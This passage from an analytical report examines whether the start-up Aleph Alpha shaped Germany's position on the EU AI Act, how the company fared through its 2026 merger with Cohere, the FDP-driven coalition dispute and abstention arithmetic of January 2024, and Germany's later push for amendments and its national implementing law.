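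Corporate Europe Observatory reports only that the joint paper's general principle appeared in Aleph Alpha's papers. The evidence of influence would be stronger if a distinctive feature of the joint paper, such as the observation period before any sanctions, had appeared there first.

France is the other likely source of the German position. A person with knowledge of the trilogue told Corporate Europe Observatory that Germany increasingly supported the French line, which suggests that Berlin was following Paris, though press accounts differ on who led. The French start-up Mistral had remarkable access to policymakers. Just over two months after it was founded in the spring of 2023, its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for digital policy. President Macron also invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas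 Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" make an announcement based on it the next.

Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, France's state secretary for digital affairs until 2022. He helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. Polu's remark is better evidence of influence than anything reported about Aleph Alpha, because someone who was present connected a specific conversation to a specific decision. But Polu is from Dust, not Mistral, and had an obvious interest in sounding important.

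In October 2023, officials from Germany, France and Italy met industry representatives to discuss cooperation on AI. Habeck said afterwards that Europe needed "an innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". Corporate Europe Observatory describes this meeting as the culmination of the start-ups' lobbying. But the meeting also gave three governments with similar industrial ambitions an opportunity to agree on a common position, which they did within weeks.

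The American companies lobbied hard too. On 13 October, Microsoft asked member states to confine the rules to the most capable foundation models. A few days later, Google asked the negotiators to reject a separate tier for advanced models. Meta sent member states a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of articles. The joint paper rejected tiers, so on this point Germany ended up closer to Google than to Microsoft.

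This fits poorly with the theory that Germany was simply acting for Aleph Alpha. A strict tier for the most powerful models, with little or nothing below it, would have burdened the company's American competitors and probably spared the company itself. A government that cared only about Aleph Alpha's commercial advantage had good reason to ask for such a tier. Perhaps Aleph Alpha hoped to build models large enough to fall into the upper tier, or shared the three governments' worry that customers would trust unregulated suppliers less. Its lobby papers might settle the question, but the watchdogs' accounts of them do not mention tiers.

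The second half of the claim, that Germany moved the Act, is partly true. Corporate Europe Observatory is right that the December deal dropped most of what Parliament had wanted from foundation-model providers, including checks on fundamental rights. But Parliament had already given up uniform duties by late October, before Germany objected. The deal also imposed binding duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, which Aleph Alpha's papers and the joint paper had all opposed. German resistance may well have helped to keep the list of duties short.

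Aleph Alpha probably had some influence. Ministers were meeting Andrulis about twice a month on average and are unlikely to have ignored him completely, and the company gave them a concrete German example to set against Parliament's text. But much of that influence may have come from the company's existence rather than its lobbying. Having a German developer of foundation models made it easier for Habeck and Wissing to argue that binding rules threatened a German industry, and they could have made that argument even if Andrulis had never come to Meseberg. The ministries' drafts from the summer and autumn of 2023 would be the best evidence for distinguishing between these explanations.

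### Andrulis on the finished Act

Aleph Alpha's public response to the deal of 8 December was fairly mild. On 12 December the company said it "moderately welcomes" the result. Andrulis criticised the Act on 24 January 2024, while the coalition was still arguing over how Germany should vote. On 30 January, the day Wissing dropped his opposition, Andrulis called the Act "not horrible". Shortly before Parliament voted in March, Corporate Europe Observatory quoted him as saying that the current version was "fine" and that a lot of work had led to "significant improvements on the finish line".

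Andrulis's last remark is weak evidence that Aleph Alpha shaped the Act. He did not say whose work or which improvements he meant, and he could have been satisfied with the law without having influenced it. Aleph Alpha's largest model of 2023 was far below the threshold for the strictest duties, so the company had reason to be relieved whoever set the threshold. The remark does sound like a lobbyist claiming success, and Corporate Europe Observatory presents it that way, next to a statement by Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, that the Act was "perfectly manageable".

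Nothing Aleph Alpha said in public suggests that it still wanted Germany to block the text in January. Its criticism of 24 January came at a time when it could have encouraged the FDP to hold out, and Andrulis may have said something different in private. But a company that wanted the law to fail would hardly have begun by welcoming it, even moderately. The KI Bundesverband, to which Aleph Alpha belongs, also criticised the text in January but was wary of seeing it fail.

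This was also consistent with Andrulis's strongest complaint in May 2023, which was legal uncertainty. If Germany had rejected the Act, that uncertainty would have lasted longer, with no guarantee of a better text. In 2025, when changes to the Act were under discussion, Andrulis worried that reopening it would create new uncertainty. The January dispute, in which Wissing objected to the text as a whole, is therefore hard to explain as a continuation of Aleph Alpha's campaign over model rules.

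### The national champion after 2023

The lobbying assumed that Germany had, or could soon have, a foundation-model developer able to compete with the American companies. In November 2023, Aleph Alpha announced a funding round of more than $500 million, which made this seem more credible than it had in the spring. Investors normally buy shares in a funding round, but most of this money apparently came in other forms. According to Europe Alternatives, only about €110 million was equity, and the rest was research funding for a separate entity, Aleph Alpha Research, and commitments to place orders.

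The directory took that breakdown from Wikipedia, so the exact figure may be wrong. If it is right, equity made up less than a quarter of the headline sum, though still about four times the €28 million that Andrulis had given in May as the company's total funding. A company can spend equity investment as it likes, for instance on training a larger model, whereas an order commits it to delivering something to a customer. The $500 million that some politicians compared with OpenAI's funding was therefore not equivalent to it.

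Aleph Alpha soon gave up trying to keep pace with the most capable models, but it did not abandon language models altogether. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, writes that the company left the foundation-model business in mid-2024 and turned to software that clients use to build chatbots and other applications. In October 2026, however, dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) reported that it had released a new language model, Kolibri, for public administration and industry.

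The change altered the company's interest in the rules. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* that in July 2025 the company told the Commission it would sign the code's chapters on transparency and copyright but not the one on systemic risk. Aleph Alpha no longer tried to build models powerful enough for that chapter to apply. Bertuzzi also notes that its business now included fine-tuning other companies' models, which means training them further for a particular purpose. Firms that do this depend on what the original developer discloses. Less than two years after Germany had opposed binding duties on model developers, its leading developer had thus partly become the kind of downstream company that those duties were meant to help.

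Aleph Alpha kept lobbying and spent somewhat more on it. For 2025 it reported spending between €50,001 and €60,000 and using half a full-time post, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). The Act was in force by then, and the company was asking for practical, unbureaucratic and uniform implementation across the EU that considered the interests of providers based in Germany.

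The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reports that Andrulis had to step down as chief executive some months before the company announced a merger with Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI models for businesses, in April 2026. The companies presented the deal in Berlin alongside the digital ministers of both countries, and the German government was to become an anchor customer, according to The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin*. Reports put the value of the combined company at about $20 billion, with 90 percent going to Cohere's shareholders and 10 percent to Aleph Alpha's. Although the deal was announced as a merger, a person familiar with it told the Canadian technology site BetaKit that Cohere was buying Aleph Alpha, according to Riehl (2026) in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*.

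The two companies signed a definitive agreement on 16 September 2026. The new company will be called Cohere, with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research centre in Heidelberg. Cohere said the transaction still needed final regulatory approvals. The companies expected to complete it before the end of the year, but by early December there was no report that they had.

The national-champion premise failed fairly clearly. Germany did not get an independent developer of frontier models, although the shareholders' one-tenth stake would be worth around $2 billion on paper. In 2023 the German government hoped for a German or at least a European supplier, but by 2026 it accepted one shared with Canada. Fortune (2026) places the merger among efforts by "middle powers" such as Canada, France and Germany to build "sovereign AI", alternatives to American and Chinese technology that they control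 themselves.

Aleph Alpha changed course in mid-2024, about a year before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Customers and investors may have reacted to the rules in advance, as Andrulis said they were already doing in 2023, but they also had other reasons for doubt, including the cost of training larger models and the much greater funds of the American competitors. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the AI Act drove Aleph Alpha out of the race. The company's decline also does not show that the government protected it in vain or that lighter rules would have saved it, because nobody can observe how it would have done under Article 28b or under the code of conduct in the joint paper.

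Mistral, which operates under the same Act, is the closest available comparison. Riehl notes that in September 2026 it announced that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion. The Act therefore did not make it impossible to build a large European model company. But Mistral differed from Aleph Alpha in its founders, investors, products and home market, so comparing just these two companies cannot isolate the law's effect on either.

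## From reservation to consent: the coalition dispute of January 2024

After the deal of 8 December 2023, Germany had to decide whether it could accept the Act as a whole. On 13 December, the Bundestag's digital committee asked the government for its view. The government could not yet give a final answer. Negotiators had agreed on the main points in a session of about 38 hours, but Parliament and the Council presidency were still writing the complete text.

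Franziska Brantner, the Green state secretary at the Economy Ministry, was nevertheless pleased. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023), she told the committee that the result was very close to what Germany had proposed on both biometrics and foundation models, and that the government had feared worse. She welcomed the exemption for research and development and the rules for regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can test new systems under supervision. She also said that Germany had never wanted to exclude foundation models from the regulation and had only wanted codes of practice for the smaller ones. Her account softened the joint paper's position, which had rejected tiers and proposed self-regulation for all foundation models.

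Wissing appeared before the committee later that afternoon and was more reserved. He said he did not want Europe to become the most strictly regulated market and would look closely at the written result. He worried most that nobody could foresee the effects of a law regulating the technology itself. AI might develop so fast that the rules soon no longer fitted, he thought, and developers might then leave. He declined to judge the deal before he had the text, because people would quickly accuse him of wanting to reject it, which he said was not his aim.

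Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU told Wissing that he liked the minister's position in the press, but that the officials from the Economy and Justice Ministries had not mentioned it. Wissing replied that the ministries coordinated closely and always found a common position very quickly, but in January they went several weeks without agreeing on one.

### What the FDP objected to

The FDP's longest-standing objection was to biometric surveillance, such as cameras that identify passers-by by their faces. Svenja Hahn, an FDP member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act, opposed the agreed text on this point, Visser reported on 12 January. She called it "unspeakable" that the Spanish presidency had let the final text depart from the trilogue deal in crucial points. A year earlier, the FDP-Fraktion (2023), the party's group in the Bundestag, had reminded the government that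 the coalition agreement promised to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces through European law.

Hahn had good grounds for the complaint. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the Justice Ministry told the committee in December that Germany had wanted to ban real-time biometric identification in public without exceptions, but had found no majority in the Council. France, for one, wanted to be able to use it at the Olympic Games. The deal banned it in principle but allowed it in a few cases of serious crime, with a judge's approval and only to find a specific person.

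But this was a poor reason to reject the Act. Meyer-Cabri also explained that no member state would have to introduce such surveillance, and that states could probably set stricter national rules. Germany could therefore keep such cameras off its streets. Without the Act, other governments would not have been bound even by its limited restrictions.

The FDP's other objections were about burdens on business. Mangin's *Artificial intelligence* reports that in mid-January Paris and Berlin wanted to revisit the rules for general-purpose AI because they feared for their national champions. Mangin attributes this wish to Berlin as a whole, but it probably came from the FDP side, since Brantner had just praised those rules and Wissing had warned against regulating technology.

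Wissing raised concerns about the burdens on small and medium-sized firms and about double regulation, where a product has to satisfy two laws that deal with the same risk. A manufacturer of an AI system that reads X-rays, for example, already had to comply with EU law on medical devices. According to IAPP, Wissing's spokesman told Politico that the ministry had asked the Commission to clarify that the Act did not apply to the use of AI in medical devices.

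These objections were consistent with a liberal programme but hard to negotiate, because the FDP wanted a stricter law on surveillance and a lighter one on business. According to a CDU/CSU question to the Bundestag, Wissing had warned since January 2023 against an Act that relied mainly on bans, while his party wanted at least one ban tightened. Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU had made both complaints about the deal in December and called it the "worst of both worlds". No single amendment could have met both complaints, and any government that reopened the text to address one would have invited other governments to seek different changes.

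### The case for saying yes

The SPD and the Greens shared the objection to biometric surveillance but still wanted Germany to approve the Act. Marvi and Zorn (2024) gave the Social Democrats' reasons in *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act* on the day of the vote. They argued that the Act would protect people from discrimination, widespread surveillance and manipulation, and would help companies through sandboxes, free research and legal certainty. They wrote that it would be "fatal" to throw away the results of years of negotiation. They wanted to correct the Act's weak points in Germany by using the leeway it gives member states to add protection at work and against biometric identification.

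The Greens had taken much the same view in the December committee meeting. Tabea Rößner said it was right to conclude the trilogue because the deal created rules and legal certainty. Tobias Bacherle found it worrying that biometric surveillance had even been up for discussion, but hoped for quick approval.

The FDP was not entirely united either. It also headed the Justice Ministry, whose official Meyer-Cabri had been broadly positive about the deal in December. Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024) reported that the Chancellery had intervened by 29 January and that the resistance came from the FDP, particularly Wissing's ministry.

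### Why a divided coalition abstains

A government that is not ready to approve a text can enter a reservation to show the other governments that its position is still open. A reservation does not count as a vote, and the government can withdraw it at any time. When the vote comes, the government has to vote yes, vote no or abstain.

In a decision by qualified majority, an abstention has the same effect as a no. The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* explains that only yes votes count towards the majority, so an abstention can help to form a blocking minority. Politically, the two differ because a no commits the whole government to opposing the law, and a coalition too divided to support a law is unlikely to agree to oppose it.

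Disagreements between ministries led Germany to abstain so often that people in Brussels called an abstention the "German vote". Süß (2026) explains the process in *Merz’ European Policy-making*. The German ambassador votes on instructions from Berlin. For internal-market laws, the Economy Ministry coordinates these instructions, but the other ministries have to agree. Each minister runs a ministry independently, and although the chancellor can set the general line, chancellors seldom overrule a coalition partner for fear of damaging the coalition. A single ministry can therefore prevent Germany from voting for a law.

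A minister who votes without the required agreement can cause more trouble than an abstention would. In 2017 the agriculture minister, Christian Schmidt of the CSU, voted to extend the authorisation of the weedkiller glyphosate despite the environment minister's opposition. His vote tipped the balance in the Council and caused anger in Berlin and Paris.

Wissing had threatened to abstain before. In March 2023 he held up the EU's ban on new combustion-engine cars, months after negotiators had settled it, because he wanted an assurance that cars running only on synthetic fuels could still be sold after 2035. The Commission offered a compromise. This gave the other governments reason to take his resistance in January 2024 seriously, and him some reason to hope for a concession.

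Chancellor Scholz had settled such a dispute in September 2023, when the Greens resisted part of the EU's asylum reform. Süß counts this as one of only a few times he did so. The Chancellery's role in the AI Act dispute is less clear. It may only have mediated, and Reuters and Bloomberg reported the outcome without mentioning an order from Scholz.

### Whether Germany could have blocked the Act

A blocking minority requires at least four states with more than 35 percent of the EU's population, so the effect of a German abstention depended on which other governments also withheld support.

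The governments with known doubts in January were Germany, France, Italy and Austria, and Slovakia also asked for clarifications. The official shares for 2024, in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2023/2827* (2023), were 18.72 percent for Germany, 15.11 for France, 13.25 for Italy, 2.02 for Austria and 1.21 for Slovakia. Adding them up gives these results, if every other state votes yes:

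| States that abstain or vote no | Share of EU population | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 47.08% | The Act passes, because there are only three |
| Germany, France, Italy, Austria | 49.10% | The Act fails |
| France, Italy, Austria | 30.38% | The Act passes |
| France, Italy, Austria, Slovakia | 31.59% | The Act passes |

Germany could not block the Act alone, but France, Italy and Austria, which also had doubts, would have struggled to block it without German support. They would have needed a fourth country with more than 4.62 percent of the EU's population. Besides Germany, only Spain and Poland were large enough, and Spain had just negotiated the deal. The three could also have looked for several smaller allies, but they had little time.

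With France undecided, a German abstention might have brought down the whole AI Act, which made abstaining riskier than usual. In March 2024, the coalition failed to agree on an EU ban on products made with forced labour, again because of the FDP, but Germany's abstention did not stop that law. According to Table.Media's *German abstention in decision on forced labor* (2024), 24 of the 27 governments voted for the ban.

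### The price of failure

Because of Parliament's calendar, it was hard to describe a failed vote as only a delay. Meyer-Cabri had told the Bundestag committee that Parliament's last chance to adopt the Act before the European elections was probably in early April. After that, the Act would have to wait for the next term.

The dispute worried even companies that disliked the text. On 26 January, the KI Bundesverband, which represented about 450 AI companies, warned against letting the Act fail. It said it was somewhat astonished at the dispute and questioned whether a political signal was worth that outcome. If the Act passed, it wanted quick clarifications and adjustments. It considered surveillance of public spaces mainly a matter of security policy, which politicians should settle separately. The warning weakened Wissing's position considerably, since the association spoke for many of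 the firms he wanted to protect. Aleph Alpha was not publicly urging Germany to block the text either.

The FDP had an electoral reason to hold out. A press report from the dispute over the EU's supply-chain law, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, described the party's approval ratings as "rock bottom" and quoted experts who saw this as the reason it was willing to take a stand for its voters in business. The FDP held out on that law, and Germany did not approve it. A stand for business was harder to sustain on the AI Act when an association of AI companies advised against holding out.

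### 30 January and 2 February

Wissing gave up his opposition on Tuesday 30 January. According to Visser, the Economy and Justice Ministries announced that Germany would vote yes in Coreper that Friday. Wissing spoke of an "acceptable compromise" and said he had achieved improvements that would spare small and medium-sized firms disproportionate requirements. *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act* (Ersen, Rinke and Chambers, 2024) noted that he gave no further details. He also promised that Germany would use the "maximum scope" in implementing the Act to avoid double regulation, according to Bloomberg's *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition* (2024).

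It is hard to find anything in the Act that changed because of Wissing. The text did develop between December and February, since much of it was still unwritten on 13 December. But Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* cites a source who said there were few last-minute changes. The sandboxes and the lighter rules for smaller models, both of which can help small firms, were already part of the December deal when Brantner praised them. Wissing may have meant provisions like these, or he may have obtained small, unreported changes of wording. The promise about implementation required nothing of the other governments, because it concerned only what Germany would do afterwards.

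In *EU countries give crucial nod to first-of-a-kind Artificial Intelligence law*, Bertuzzi (2024) writes that Wissing was isolated from his coalition partners and had to drop his reservations. This explanation fits the evidence better than Wissing's own account of a successful negotiation.

Germany's decision in turn left France isolated, with no realistic way to assemble a blocking minority, and France also dropped its opposition before the vote. It obtained regular updates to the threshold for systemic risk, and a recital on protecting business secrets when developers disclose information about copyrighted training material. The definition of models with systemic risk did not change. Even the updates may have been a smaller concession than they sounded, because Brantner had already told the Bundestag in December that the deal included a procedure for keeping the two tiers up to date.

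On 2 February Coreper approved the Act unanimously. Austria circulated a statement on its data protection concerns, and a source told Agence Europe that a declaration accompanied the agreement and met some governments' wishes. In Berlin, the digital association Bitkom (2024) had already welcomed the likely end of the deadlock, but said legal certainty would depend above all on how the EU and Germany interpreted and applied the rules.

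The coalition parties agreed on less than the unanimous vote suggested. Wissing wanted to use Germany's leeway to reduce the burden on companies, while Marvi and Zorn wanted to use it to strengthen protections at work and against surveillance. These aims do not always conflict, but the parties had postponed part of their dispute until implementation. The coalition broke up in November 2024, before passing an implementing law.

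### Germany and the amendment of 2026

Friedrich Merz of the CDU, who became chancellor in May 2025 in a coalition with the SPD, promised to end the "German vote". His government still abstained on genetic engineering in December 2025 because it could not agree on a position, according to Table.Media's *NGT* (2025). On the AI Act, however, the government pressed for a clear goal while the text could still be changed.

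The occasion was a package of amendments known as the AI omnibus. Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that in April 2026 Merz told German chief executives he wanted to exempt industrial AI from the Act's "regulatory straightjacket" where possible. The machinery association VDMA called this exactly the right moment and complained of double regulation, according to Plasticportal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*.

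Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May. It exempts machinery from the direct application of the AI Act wherever the Act overlaps with the Machinery Regulation. The maker of an industrial robot would handle AI-related health and safety under the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission could add requirements there for high-risk AI. The deal also postpones the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products. The negotiators planned to adopt it formally before 2 August. MedTech Europe (2026), the medical-device industry's association, attributed the machinery exemption to sustained pressure from Germany.

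In 2026, Germany again wanted more than the deal offered but intended to approve it in Coreper, according to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026). It also complained about double regulation, as it had in 2024. The two disputes differed mainly in timing and political backing. In 2024, Wissing objected after the deal, against his coalition partners, and secured no identifiable change. In 2026, the chancellor made the demand before the deal, and Germany got a carve-out.

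But the carve-out did not cover Wissing's example, medical devices. They remain subject to the Act's high-risk requirements, whatever the Commission told his ministry in 2024. DigitalEurope called this a missed opportunity and pointed out that 95 percent of Europe's medical-technology companies are small or medium-sized firms or start-ups.

The dispute over foundation models did not return in 2026. None of the changes Bracy describes removes or softens the duties of general-purpose model providers. The deal gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcing the rules for some AI systems, however, including those whose provider also developed the underlying model. Germany now sought relief from the rules on uses of AI for companies that build AI into machines. In 2023 it had presented those rules as the proper place for regulation.

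### What became of the "maximum scope"

Wissing could not have fully kept his promise through German law. The AI Act is an EU regulation and applies directly, so the Bundestag cannot exempt companies from its requirements. It can still decide which authorities supervise companies and how they handle applications, and it can support testing.

Germany published its implementing law on 28 July 2026 (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). It makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy, the central supervisor. Under the government's bill, existing regulators keep their role in their own sectors, according to the KI Bundesverband's *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026), so a bank that uses AI would deal with BaFin, its existing financial supervisor. The bill also let a company treat its application to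 test a system under real-world conditions as approved if the authority did not answer within 30 days.

These provisions come close to what Wissing promised, but they mostly reduce double supervision. A manufacturer subject to two sets of requirements still has to meet both, even if only one authority checks compliance. For machinery, relief from the requirements themselves had to come from the EU.

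Supervision also remained complicated because the bill left education, social services and some other areas to 16 state authorities, which might interpret the same rule differently. The Bundestag's digital committee responded in June by adding a joint federal-state committee and strengthening the Bundesnetzagentur's coordinating role. Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) welcomed the law because companies would at last know who was responsible for what. The Bundestag's printed version of the government bill gave 2 August 2025 as the EU's deadline for naming the authorities, which Germany missed by almost a year.
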